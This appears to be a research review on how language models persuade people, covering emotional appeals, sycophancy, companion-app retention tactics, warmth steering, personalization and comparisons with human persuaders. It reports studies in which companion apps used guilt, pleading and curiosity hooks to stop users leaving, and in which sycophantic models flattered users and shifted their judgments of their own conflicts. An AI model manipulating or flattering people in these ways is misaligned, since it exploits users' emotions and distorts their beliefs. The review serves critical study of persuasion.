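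If language models persuade through emotion and relationship, emotional appeals should work better than rational ones when a chatbot asks for donations. Flattery and warmth should change what people believe even when the arguments stay the same, and a model should become more influential as people get to know it. Researchers have tested versions of each prediction, but often by measuring people's feelings or continued use rather than their beliefs.

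### Asking for money with stories or with statistics

Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026), in *The Bots of Persuasion*, came close to the comparison that the UK studies left out, but studied donations rather than policy. They had 360 people in the EU and UK chat for three minutes with a chatbot raising money for an invented wildlife charity. Each chatbot ran on GPT-4o and was either emotional or rational, optimistic or pessimistic, and authoritative or submissive, which made eight personalities. The researchers told the emotional chatbots to use personal stories and raw grief or joy, and the rational ones to use statistics and research. All of them could make up their material and had to keep each reply under 50 words. Participants then decided how much of a virtual €10 to give to the charity.

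The researchers expected the emotional chatbots to raise more in donations than the rational ones, but they found no significant difference (p > 0.1). Whether a chatbot was emotional or rational accounted for about 0.6% of the variation in donations. Donations did not differ significantly across the eight personalities either (p = 0.07).

How large a difference could the study have missed? A factor that explains 0.6% of the variation between two equal groups corresponds to a gap of about 0.15 standard deviations. There were 181 people in the emotional groups and 179 in the rational ones, so the margin of error is roughly

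1.96 × √(1/181 + 1/179) ≈ 0.21 standard deviations.

The true gap could therefore be anywhere from zero to about 0.36 standard deviations, which would be about €1.10 if individual donations had a standard deviation of €3. Neither style is likely to raise much more than one euro out of €10 more than the other, but the study could easily have missed a difference of 50 cents, which would matter to a charity.

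The gap between the information and storytelling prompts in the UK studies was even smaller, about 0.1 standard deviations if ratings have a standard deviation of 25. Genç and colleagues would have needed more than 3,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that small.

Readers also could not always tell the two styles apart. In a separate check, 193 people correctly identified the style as emotional or rational 74% of the time overall, but only 49% and 38% of the time for the two chatbots that were both pessimistic and rational. Statistics about dying animals are upsetting, so many people may have taken these chatbots for emotional ones. That would make any real difference between the styles look smaller.

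The comparison of optimistic and pessimistic chatbots may be more informative about emotion. The pessimistic chatbots focused on loss and death and never mentioned hope. People who talked to them felt worse and rated them as less trustworthy and less competent, yet tended to give more (p = 0.05). Genç and colleagues suggest that people may give to relieve a bad mood, but did not test this. They also note that the result appears to contradict an earlier experiment in which an optimistic chatbot did better. The effect was small and borderline, and because the optimistic chatbots appealed to hope, this comparison tests one emotional appeal against another rather than against argument.

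Each extra point of empathy for the cause was associated with donating €1.89 more, and each extra point of closeness to the chatbot with €1.00 more. This fits the emotional view but doesn't establish it, because participants rated their feelings after deciding what to give, and people who have just been generous may describe themselves as more moved. The researchers randomized the chatbot's style, not the participants' empathy, and the emotional style did not produce significantly more empathy than the rational one. The experiment also had no group without a chatbot, so all eight personalities might have raised donations by similar amounts.

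### Framing a message emotionally or logically

Reviews of this research sometimes treat the question as settled in favor of logical messages. For example, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) cites two papers for the claim that prompts for emotional messages appear to produce less persuasive text than prompts for logical reasoning.

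Neither paper mainly compares emotional appeal with argument. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, ran four studies on political ads tailored to the individual. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, ran three experiments with 4,829 people to test whether messages written by models can change attitudes at all. They can, even on polarized policies such as an assault weapons ban. According to a summary in *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), the messages worked about as well as ones written by humans, and readers saw the AI's messages as factual and logical in tone. Readers' impressions of tone don't show whether logical messages persuade better than emotional ones.

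Marusich and colleagues' own experiment tested heated wording more directly, but on predictions rather than opinions. They asked 320 people to predict, for example, whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw an AI's prediction, and most also saw an explanation in neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive language. The extreme versions contained exaggerated and manipulative wording. Explanations made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, but stronger wording did not meaningfully change how accurate their decisions were. With 40 people in each condition, the experiment could have detected only large differences between wordings.

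Emotion might also help an argument persuade without being persuasive by itself. *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (2025) reports that people get worse at detecting fallacies when models frame an argument emotionally. Vivid imagery could then lead readers to accept a bad argument that they would have rejected in plain form. This is probably the most plausible way to combine the two views, because readers would still be responding to an argument, only less critically. But missing a fallacy doesn't necessarily change a reader's opinion, since people can notice that an argument is weak and still agree with its conclusion.

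That research also shows that emotional appeal is hard to measure. Models rewrote arguments using different techniques, and in 30 of 32 combinations of model and technique, annotators on average rated the new versions as more emotional than the originals. But individual annotators barely agreed, with an average correlation of 0.20. If readers can't agree on which messages are emotional, many participants in an experiment comparing "emotional" with "logical" messages may not perceive the messages as the researchers intended.

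### "I understand your perspective"

Models also use social language while they argue. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *I understand your perspective*, studied this with posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people explain an opinion, invite others to change it, and can award a "delta" to a comment that succeeds. They had Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5-turbo reply to the same posts, then used software to detect nine social dimensions in the text, such as knowledge, trust, support and similarity.

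Nearly all of the models' replies expressed trust, often by opening with the phrase in the paper's title. The models also expressed more of these dimensions per reply than humans did. When crowdworkers compared a model's reply with a human comment that had earned a delta, they judged the model's reply more likely to change the poster's view in 83% of cases. Dönmez and Falenska conclude that the models persuade through more than the quality of their arguments.

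The evidence for this conclusion is indirect, and all three models are old. The crowdworkers were guessing what would persuade somebody else, and nobody measured whether the models' replies changed any opinions. The researchers also did not vary the social language while keeping the arguments the same, so the crowdworkers may have preferred the models' replies for their clarity or their reasons. The human comments that did change minds seldom expressed trust, which was the second least common of the nine dimensions in them. They expressed knowledge and similarity more often than human comments generally did.

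In a 2024 experiment that Dönmez and Falenska summarize, Breum and colleagues had a model write arguments that conveyed assigned social dimensions, such as trust. People rated arguments that combined factual knowledge with signs of trust, support and status as the most persuasive, and they found arguments based on knowledge especially compelling. So social language seems to make a factual argument more appealing, at least in people's ratings.

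*Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) studied live debates between people and a model. Replies that used the person's own stories were rated most persuasive, while readers found only 34% of the model's logical appeals persuasive. But half of those logical appeals came just before the person's stance changed, so what people call persuasive may differ from what changes their minds. The analysis focused on participants who changed their minds, and the model chose its own strategies, so the study can't show which strategy caused the changes. A reply that uses someone's story may also address their reasoning, because the story is often their reason for holding the opinion.

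Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, randomly assigned Americans to different kinds of AI persuasion on controversial issues. Interactive messages that encouraged people to think through the issue were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message. This suggests that getting people to talk about their views, and listening to them, adds little to persuasion in a single session when the listener is a model.

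### Saying goodbye to a companion

Companion apps give users an artificial friend or partner, so relationships should matter more there than in a survey about policy. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how these apps respond when users try to leave. They had GPT-4o play a user in six popular apps, chat for four exchanges and then say goodbye, 200 times per app. In five of the apps, an average of 37% of the replies to the goodbye used an emotional tactic to keep the user there, ranging from 13.5% in Chai to 59% in PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellness, never used one.

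The researchers then tested whether the tactics work. They had 1,161 Americans chat with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and send a farewell message. Jessie answered with one of six randomly assigned replies. Participants could then leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. The last column covers only people who wrote back at least once, with 50 coded conversations for each tactic.

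| Jessie's reply to the farewell | Extra seconds | Extra messages | Responses showing curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a calm day (control) | 16 | 0.23 | not coded |
| Has "one more thing" to say first | 98 | 3.60 | 100% |
| Grabs the user's arm and forbids them to go | 63 | 1.59 | 13% |
| Complains about not getting an answer | 55 | 1.46 | 24% |
| Asks if the user is leaving already | 43 | 0.98 | 11% |
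| Needs the user and begs them to stay | 42 | 0.93 | 2% |

Every tactic kept people longer than the polite goodbye did, and none of them offered an argument for staying. The researchers randomized the message and measured what people did, so the result is good evidence that a model can influence behavior without giving reasons.

It is weaker evidence that emotional attachment was responsible. The most effective reply was the least emotional of the five. The researchers call it an appeal to the fear of missing out, but it works by withholding information, and people mostly wrote back to ask what Jessie wanted to say. The pleading reply, which comes closest to an appeal to guilt or pity, had the smallest effect. Participants' self-reported curiosity and anger helped explain why they kept chatting, but guilt and enjoyment did not. These findings are correlational because the researchers assigned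 the messages, not the feelings.

Many people also stayed only long enough to be polite or to object. Of those who wrote back, 75% repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% replied courteously, sometimes reassuring Jessie that she had done nothing wrong. The researchers had told participants to say goodbye, so participants may have been in less of a hurry than people who actually needed to leave.

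In another experiment with 1,160 people, De Freitas and colleagues tested whether chatting for longer made people more susceptible. The "one more thing" reply worked just as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen. That counts against the idea that this tactic depends on rapport, but fifteen minutes is too short to build much of a relationship. The researchers say guilt might work better in much longer or more intimate relationships.

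Emotional pressure can keep someone chatting for another minute but also make them less willing to come back. A further 1,137 people each read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app. The average was 70 out of 100 for the pleading reply, compared with 46 for a neutral goodbye and 43 for "one more thing".

### Does flattery change minds?

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users and flatter them. It is an unusual method of persuasion because it mostly moves people further toward views they already lean toward. It could still have a large influence, for example by convincing someone who has treated a friend badly that she did nothing wrong.

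Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this case in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with a model randomly assigned either to endorse what they had done or not. People who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a 7-point scale, and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. In an experiment with 804 people and imaginary conflicts, the effects on both judgments about the conflict were larger. These effects appeared whether the replies sounded human or machine-like, so they seem to come from being told that one is right rather than from a warm manner.

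In this experiment, the researchers randomized the flattery and found an effect on a belief, but they did not keep the reasons the same. The sycophantic model was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's perspective. Someone who has heard only reasons in her favor might conclude that she was right even without flattery. The result shows that a validating model can change people's judgments, but not how much of the change comes from the pleasure of validation and how much from hearing one side.

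A model that refuses to endorse someone's behavior may also change her mind, so the gap between it and the sycophantic model could come partly from the critical model. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) addresses this by comparing a sycophantic model with a neutral one and, in two of its studies, also with one that challenges the user. But the outcome named in its title is how people feel about talking to other humans, which isn't an opinion anyone argued for.

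Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave about 1,500 Americans ten decisions each, from a pool of 30 that included investing money, sharing it with a stranger and judging an economic policy. For each decision, people first stated which way they were leaning. They then decided without talking to an AI (the control group), after a chat with an ordinary model, or after a chat with a model instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

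Even the ordinary model was sycophantic. It gave 63% more arguments for the person's leaning than against it, and it was agreeable and flattering in all 30 tasks. Yet the chats brought the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. If flattery determined the outcome, their choices should have moved further apart. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that they would.

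They think the model's information outweighed its flattery. Chats with the ordinary model also made people more accurate in tasks with a correct answer. On this account, a person who gets three reasons for her plan and two against it may learn more from the two against, because she had already thought of the other three.

The more sycophantic model brought people's choices together less than the ordinary one did, though it did not push them significantly further apart than having no chat. But the instruction to be more sycophantic also made the model even more selective about which considerations it raised, so this experiment, like Cheng and colleagues', cannot separate the effect of tone from the effect of the reasons given. Participants found the more sycophantic model less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, whereas Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred the flattering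 model. This may be because Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary model was already agreeable, and people may want only a limited amount of validation.

Conlon and Schwardmann also summarize two experiments in which flattery or agreement affected trust and attitudes differently. In Sun and Wang's experiment, a model that agreed with people without flattering them gained their trust but hardly changed their attitudes to self-driving cars. Rathje and colleagues found that standard models had no effect on attitudes to four polarized political issues, but explicitly sycophantic models, or ones designed to be the opposite, sometimes did.

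Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, found a similar split in decisions about charitable giving. About 420 people decided how to divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with a model, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The model affirmed what the person planned to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. People also rated the model as much more trustworthy and convincing. Yet average donations did not differ significantly, at £25.80 after talking to the model, £28.30 after talking to a human and £30.40 without advice.

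Trust and flattery alone seem to have done little here, but this was not a test of persuasion. Nobody had asked the advisers to push for a particular amount, and when they did suggest one, the models and the humans suggested almost the same, about £36. The estimate is also imprecise, since talking to the model could have lowered donations by as much as £10 or raised them by £1 compared with no advice. The model offered more facts than the human advisers as well as more agreement, so the result doesn't favor the view that facts persuade either. To learn whether trust makes advice more powerful, researchers would have to have a trusted and a distrusted adviser make the same recommendation. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that models that do have a goal can get people to act.

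### Four weeks with a warmer model

A single conversation can't test the claim that a model's influence grows as people get to know it. The best evidence comes from Kirk and colleagues, who had the 2,028 people in their survey talk to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

The researchers controlled the model's warmth with a steering vector, a pattern they added to the model's internal activity while it wrote. They varied how much of it they added or subtracted to create five versions, ranging from cold and formal to strongly relationship-seeking. The warm versions joked, disclosed things about themselves, and claimed to have feelings and experiences. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or UK policy debates.

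On 0–100 scales, people rated the warmer versions 5 points more likable than the colder ones, but no more helpful. Those who had the warmer versions also felt 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and their desire for future AI companionship was about 6 points higher. Their reliance on the model, which included acting on its advice, was nearly 3 points higher. Talking about personal matters instead of politics raised reliance by almost 9 points, so the topic may matter more than the model's manner. But part of that difference comes from the reliance measure itself, which also included wanting to discuss problems with the model.

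After four weeks, people who had the warmer models believed more strongly that AI is conscious, by about 5 points. A single conversation had no significant effect on 1,506 other people. This is the clearest case of a relationship changing what people think about the world, but there are two problems with it. The people with one conversation answered a month later, so an initial effect may have faded. Also, a model's claim to have feelings resembles evidence that AI is conscious, so people may have been persuaded by that claim, which is a bad reason, and not by affection.

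Moderately warm models produced the most attachment, while the warmest version put people off. People found the warm models more engaging, but that advantage shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 by the twentieth. In *CompanionSim* (2026), women in a US sample liked and trusted chatbots less when the chatbots used companionship language, and men showed no significant effect. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people chatted with a companion every day or played word games. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games were more habit-forming than the companion.

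Studies have therefore mostly not tested a relationship like Dana's six months with her chatbot. The closest test is Kirk and colleagues' trial, in which one group spent four weeks discussing UK policy with a warm or a cold model. But the trial's main outcomes were how people felt about the model, how they felt in general and what they believed about AI. They did not include whether the warm model changed people's opinions on the policies more than the cold one did.

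## The case that personalization does the work

People who talk to a chatbot for months tell it a lot about themselves, and many who worry about AI persuasion think this information is the main danger. A politician on television has to make the same case to everyone, but a chatbot could use the fact that someone is anxious, religious or short of money to choose the appeal most likely to work on them, and send their neighbor a different one.

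Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, explain why language models made this worry more urgent. Personalized persuasion requires working out what someone is like and then writing a message to suit them. Software could already infer what people were like from their Facebook likes, credit card spending or the wording of their posts, but a human had to write the messages. A language model can write a separate message for every customer or voter at almost no cost. Because everyone would see something different, reconstructing what a particular person had read would also be nearly impossible.

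*Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* describes a less deliberate version of the problem. A chatbot merges many sources into one account and adapts that account to the information it has about the user, who can't easily see what the chatbot left out.

According to *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*, people usually expect personalization to work because a message that fits someone's traits seems more relevant to her and makes her think of herself.

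### When targeting can help

Personalization can help only if different people respond best to different messages. Suppose a campaign has two messages about the speed limit, and half the voters are anxious. The numbers are invented and show how many points each message moves each group.

| Message | Anxious voters | Relaxed voters | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger to children | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Friendlier streets | 5 | 6 | 5.5 |

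If the campaign can send only one message, it should choose the danger message, which gains 6 points. If it knows who is anxious, it can send each group the better message for that group and gain (8 + 6) / 2 = 7 points. If it misclassifies everyone, it gains only (5 + 4) / 2 = 4.5. It has to classify more than 60% of people correctly to do better than sending everyone the danger message. If the danger message were best for both groups, knowing who is anxious would not help.

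In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) cite research suggesting that political messages often affect different kinds of people in broadly similar ways.

### Ads matched to personality

Matz and colleagues ran seven small experiments with 1,788 people in total, using GPT-3 and an early version of ChatGPT. In the first, GPT-3 wrote pairs of iPhone ads for opposite personalities, such as "someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic" and "someone who is reserved and quiet". The 120 participants said which ad in each pair was more effective and took a personality test. On average, people who scored one standard deviation higher on extraversion shifted 0.40 standard deviations toward the ad written for extraverts. Openness and conscientiousness had similar effects, but the researchers detected no effect for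 agreeableness. In a repeat with 471 people, the effects were smaller, and telling people that an AI had written the ads for different personalities made no significant difference.

People therefore seem to prefer ads written for people like them. This doesn't show that such an ad works better than an ordinary one, because GPT-3 wrote every ad for one personality or its opposite. An extravert may just have disliked the ad written for introverts.

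Only the last experiment compared tailored ads with generic ones. ChatGPT wrote 297 people an ad for a weekend in Rome and another for Nike sneakers, each based on the person's most distinctive trait. When only the first ad each person saw was counted, the tailored Rome ad scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher for effectiveness than a generic one, and people said they would pay $117 more for the trip. For the sneakers, neither difference was significant.

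Even the Rome result has another possible explanation. The tailored examples printed in the paper are all longer than the generic one and have livelier details, such as sleeping in or dancing until sunrise, so they may have been better ads for anybody. To find out, the researchers would have had to show some people an ad tailored to somebody else.

Simchon and colleagues found a similar preference with political ads. In their first study, a language model estimated how much each of ten real Facebook ads would appeal to people high in openness, and the researchers compared those estimates with each participant's openness. Participants tended to rate an ad as more persuasive when the two matched more closely. But this study also measured ratings of the ads rather than changes in opinion.

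### Debating an opponent who has your profile

The most widely cited result comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 Americans debated either another person or GPT-4 for about ten minutes, on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. In half of the debates, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

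Debating GPT-4 when it had personal information about the participant raised the odds of agreeing more with the opponent by 81.2%, compared with debating a human who lacked that information. A percentage increase in odds can make an effect sound larger than it is. If 40% of people who debated a human ended up above some level of agreement, their odds were 40 to 60, or 0.67. Raising those odds by 81.2% gives 1.21, which corresponds to 55% of people.

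Part of this increase comes from replacing the human with GPT-4. Without the personal information, GPT-4 raised the odds by an estimated 21.9%, which in this example takes the share from 40% to 45%. The information itself therefore multiplied the odds by

1.812 / 1.219 ≈ 1.49,

an increase of about 49%.

The original paper reported that this increase was statistically significant. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew that claim in *Author Correction* because of a calculation error. The corrected estimate is 48.7%, with a 95% interval from −2.9% to +127.6% (p = 0.07). The profile may have made no difference or may have more than doubled the odds, and about 150 debates of each kind are too few to determine which.

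Other researchers have misread the 81.2% figure. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* cites it as the gain over a persuader without personal data and as evidence of a consensus that personalization is decisive. The paper's own experiment can't test that view because all of its persuasive texts were personalized.

Human debaters did no better with the personal information than without it, although they had only a few minutes to use it. GPT-4 wrote in much the same style with or without the information. Salvi and colleagues suspect that the model used it to choose which issues to raise rather than how to write about them.

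### Against a good generic message

Hackenburg and Margetts had GPT-4 write 200-word messages on four US political issues and measured people's opinions afterwards. Some people received a message based on up to nine of their own demographic and political attributes, and others received one based on incorrect attributes or one that used no personal data. Most of the personality experiments lacked this comparison.

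| Message | Persuasive effect, in points |
|---|---|
| No personal data | 6.20 |
| Correct attributes | 4.83 |
| Incorrect attributes | 3.12 |

The tailored messages did slightly worse than the generic ones, but not significantly (p = 0.23). That p-value implies a margin of error of about 2.2 points, so tailoring could have reduced persuasion by as much as 3.6 points or increased it by as much as 0.8. Giving GPT-4 more attributes didn't help significantly either. On sanctions against China, the generic message moved people by 11.9 points and the tailored one by 7.3.

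Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best argument for a policy may depend little on the audience. GPT-4 may also have misjudged what particular groups think, or reduced them to stereotypes. A model asked to write for a young Democratic woman may skip its best argument and use one it associates with young Democratic women instead.

Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, who worked on the personality experiments, objected that the messages were barely personalized and that demographic facts are a poor substitute for psychological traits. The first objection has some support. People who received a message tailored to them were only about 4 percentage points more likely than those who received a generic one to say that it would best persuade someone "somewhat similar" to themselves. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agree that better personalization might work, but point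 out that demographic facts are what political campaigns actually have.

Argyle and colleagues also found no clear advantage for personalization in two experiments, on immigration and on politics in schools, with about 3,700 Americans in total. Messages that GPT-4 tailored to a person's background and views were about as persuasive as generic ones. When the researchers had a model summarize each message's main argument in a sentence, the summaries largely overlapped, so the tailoring seems to have changed the presentation but left the argument much the same. The result might have been different if GPT-4 had used the profiles to find different arguments, as it may have done in the debates.

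That design could have missed an advantage of less than about 1.5 points. The UK studies by Hackenburg and colleagues were large enough to find a smaller one, and tested three ways of personalizing a conversation:

- Prompting: the researchers gave the model the person's initial opinion score and written explanation of it.
- Fine-tuning: they trained models further on conversations, about half of which came with the person's opinion, explanation and nine other details, such as age, party and trust in AI.
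- Personalized reward model: they gave all of this information to the reward model that picked the replies.

On average, personalization added 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no personalization method added more than 1 point in any study. The average gain was about a twentieth of the effect of a typical persuasive conversation. Telling the model to use facts added more than five times as much as personalization did.

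These results conflict less than they seem to, because a true gain of about half a point would fit the UK studies and be too small for any of the other three experiments on political opinions to detect.

Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, tested whether personalized posts increase charitable giving. In two experiments with about 650 Americans each, people read short posts for six cancer charities and divided a real 10-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5 and human writers wrote the posts. Some were tailored to the reader's age group, gender, politics and religiosity, some were tailored to a different kind of reader, and some were generic. In the first experiment, tailored posts raised no more than generic ones, and those tailored to a different kind of reader raised the least. In the second, a tailored post received 13.7% of the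 bonus on average and a generic one 11.1%.

That is a difference of about a quarter of a cent, and it combines posts by GPT-4.5 with posts by people. The researchers used the same GPT-4.5 posts in both experiments but hired new human writers for the second, who wrote for people like themselves, so the gain may come partly from the new writers. It also doesn't show that personalization makes people more generous, since a cent given to one charity couldn't go to another.

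### Why the results seem to conflict

| Experiment | What the persuader knew | Comparison | Outcome | Advantage of personalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues, Rome ad | One personality trait | Generic ad | Rated effectiveness | About 0.3 standard deviations |
| Salvi and colleagues, corrected | Six personal facts | GPT-4 without them | Opinion after a debate | 48.7% higher odds, not significant |
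| Hackenburg and Margetts | Up to nine attributes | Generic message | Opinion | −1.4 points, not significant |
| Argyle and colleagues | Background and views | Generic message | Opinion | No clear difference |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Opinion and reasons, sometimes with nine more details | Conversation without them | Opinion | +0.43 points |
| Caffier and colleagues, second experiment | Age group, gender, politics, religiosity | Generic post | Share of a 10-cent bonus | +2.6 percentage points |

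Much of the disagreement comes from what researchers compared personalization with. Its effect looks large when compared with a human debater or an ad for the opposite personality, and much smaller when compared with a good generic message. Caffier and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a personalized chat raised more for charity than an unpersonalized chat about an unrelated topic. The appeal alone could have produced the extra donations.

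The size of the effect also depends on which outcome is measured. If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, a gain of 0.43 points is about 0.02 standard deviations, compared with 0.3 for ratings of the Rome ad. People can like an ad without wanting the product more. When Matz and colleagues showed each person only one ad from a pair, people rated the matching ad as more effective but weren't willing to pay significantly more. An effect can also fail to show up in ratings. In the second charity experiment, people rated GPT-4.5's tailored and generic posts almost identically, at 4.93 and 4.94 out of 7.

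Ratings by another model are even weaker evidence. *Ψ-Bench* (2026) reports significantly stronger persuasion when a model can see the other party's full profile, but a judge model produced the scores. The meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues doesn't settle the question either, because only one of its 12 effect sizes involved personalization, and that one came from the GPT-4 debates.

Teeny and Matz may be right that personality is more useful than demographics, but these experiments can't show it. The ones that used personality collected ratings and hypothetical prices, while the ones that used demographics mostly measured opinions. A fair test would give a model people's personality scores and measure how far its messages changed their opinions compared with a generic message.

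*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* suggests that personalization might help more in conversation than in a single message. The UK studies found only a small gain from personalization in conversation. A profile of the person may be less useful in a conversation because she soon tells the model what she thinks.

### Answering the person or answering the reason

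Suppose Ray is a retired electrician of 61 who votes Republican and scores high on conscientiousness. He tells a chatbot that the Moon landings were fake, because the flag waves in the film and there is no wind on the Moon. The chatbot could reply in either of these ways:

- From his profile: "You spent your career doing careful work that people relied on. So did the American engineers and technicians behind Apollo, and they deserve the credit for it."
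- From his reason: "A rod along the top edge held the flag out. It swung when the astronauts twisted the pole, and there was no air to slow it down."

The profile reply is personalized and would suit many conscientious tradesmen, but it doesn't explain the flag. The reason reply is responsive to what Ray noticed, so it would work just as well for a 20-year-old student who had noticed the same thing. It would not help Ray if he had asked why the photographs show no stars.

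The conspiracy dialogues were responsive, in that the model fitted its case closely to each believer by answering that person's reasons. Finding that demographic data adds little therefore doesn't show that individual fit is unimportant. Caffier and colleagues call the dialogues personalized, and a reader could easily mistake them for proof that profiles are powerful.

The gain of 0.43 points in the UK studies doesn't show that either. Some of the personalized models had the person's written reasons from the start, but the comparison models also talked to the person and could learn her objections within a turn or two. This comparison measured how much it helps to know someone's reasons in advance. To measure how much it helps to answer them at all, researchers would need to compare the model with one that never hears them.

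Comparing conversations with single messages comes closer to testing responsiveness, but the results are mixed. Conversations were more persuasive than single messages in the UK, but not in the experiments by Argyle and colleagues, even when the model argued directly and had information about the person's background. Neither comparison isolates responsiveness, because conversations also leave room for more facts.

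Responsiveness may also achieve little without evidence, since the dialogue without counterevidence in *Just the facts* had no detectable effect. But a later analysis of the conversations shows that the versions also differed in rapport, empathy and storytelling, so the lack of evidence may not be the only reason.

A better test would use incorrect profiles, as the microtargeting experiment did. Researchers could give half of the believers an answer to their own reasons and the other half an answer to somebody else's reasons for the same belief, with equally good facts and about the same length. If both groups changed their minds equally, the persuasion would come from the facts rather than from matching them to the person's reasons. None of these experiments did this. Answering Ray's point about the flag would probably work better than answering one he never raised, but how much better is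 unknown.

### What a long memory could add

These experiments gave models a short profile, a few survey answers or one personality trait, not months of someone's private conversations. The models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4.5, are also out of date, and Hackenburg and Margetts expected later ones to be better at personalization.

Dana's chat history would contain things no survey covers. She might have mentioned in March that she nearly hit a cyclist, or that she stopped trusting the council after an argument over a parking permit. The history could also show that she tends to change her mind when she sees figures and gets annoyed when someone quotes experts.

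*MERIT* (2026) describes a system that keeps this kind of record for persuasive conversations that recur over several years. The system records past sessions, how trusting and receptive the other party currently is, which strategies have worked, and how that party negotiates and makes concessions. The paper frames its work around personas, and whether such a memory would change real people's opinions is a separate question.

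A long memory might make personalization more effective, because the model could check what worked before instead of guessing from a demographic profile. In the speed limit example, that could raise its success rate above the required 60%. Argyle and colleagues describe earlier research in which Ben Tappin and others tested messages in advance and used machine learning to select the ones that worked best on particular groups. According to Hackenburg and Margetts, this gave targeting an advantage, but only on some issues.

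A long memory would also make it harder to separate personalization from responsiveness. If the chatbot brings up the cyclist, it is using stored data about Dana, but it may also be answering a reason she gave in March. Stored data can also be out of date. If Dana no longer distrusts the council, a message that appeals to her distrust could do worse than a generic one, as the messages based on incorrect attributes did.

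Researchers could test whether personalization makes a model more persuasive by asking volunteers to share their chat histories and randomly choosing whose histories the model can read. A third group could talk to a model that had read a stranger's history, to check whether any gain came from information about the person being persuaded. People with the most revealing histories would probably be the least willing to take part.

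## Why models out-persuade skilled humans

Human persuaders can also offer facts, show warmth and adapt to the person they are talking to. If models still persuade more than skilled humans do, either models should be doing something differently or people should be responding differently to them. Researchers have proposed that models persuade more because they supply more information, sound more certain or meet less resistance.

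Until recently, it wasn't clear that models were more persuasive than humans. A December 2025 meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues pooled 12 comparisons between models and humans, with 17,422 participants. On average, the models did better by 0.02 standard deviations (95% interval −0.05 to 0.09), which is practically nothing. But the results varied widely, and the researchers attribute about 76% of that variation to real differences between the studies rather than to chance.

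Their search ended in May 2025, and five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. In seven, people read a single message instead of having a conversation. When the researchers analyzed the model, topic and format together, models did much better against humans in conversations than in single messages. But that analysis estimated five differences from 12 results, so it could easily be fitting noise, and format made no significant difference on its own. The rough parity is therefore weak evidence of how a recent model would do in a conversation against a good human persuader.

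### Debaters, canvassers and tournament winners

In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues compared language models with human persuaders. The humans included 132 ordinary people, 87 people who had come through a four-round online persuasion tournament, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. There were also 19 canvassers from a UK fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers. The experts could prepare in advance and compete for cash bonuses of £1,000. The canvassers received the issues a week beforehand and earned £140 an hour.

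Participants rated one of ten UK policies, exchanged typed messages with a human or a model, and rated the policy again. A typical conversation had six turns and lasted 14 minutes. Nobody told participants whether their partner was a human or a model. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all had instructions to lead with information, the strategy that had worked best in the 2025 UK studies.

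The models were more persuasive than every group they faced. In the first two studies, they moved opinion by an average of 13.9 points compared with a non-political chat. They beat the elite debaters by 4.6 to 6.0 points, depending on which studies the comparison includes. In the third study, the canvassers moved opinion by 6.9 points, and the models beat them by 5.9 (95% interval 4.3 to 7.5). In a further experiment, a model raised more money for charity than canvassers did.

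Individual skill seems to have made surprisingly little difference among the human persuaders. The researchers estimate that true effectiveness within a group had a standard deviation of only about 0.7 points. If the average debater was 6 points behind the models, a debater who matched them would have to be more than eight standard deviations above that average. The estimate for the debaters is rough, because each held only about 18 conversations and the researchers had to take the 0.7 from the other groups. Still, if persuasion depended mostly on talent, we would expect a group that includes world champions to contain a few people who came close to the models. The small spread suggests that something common to all the human persuaders held them back.

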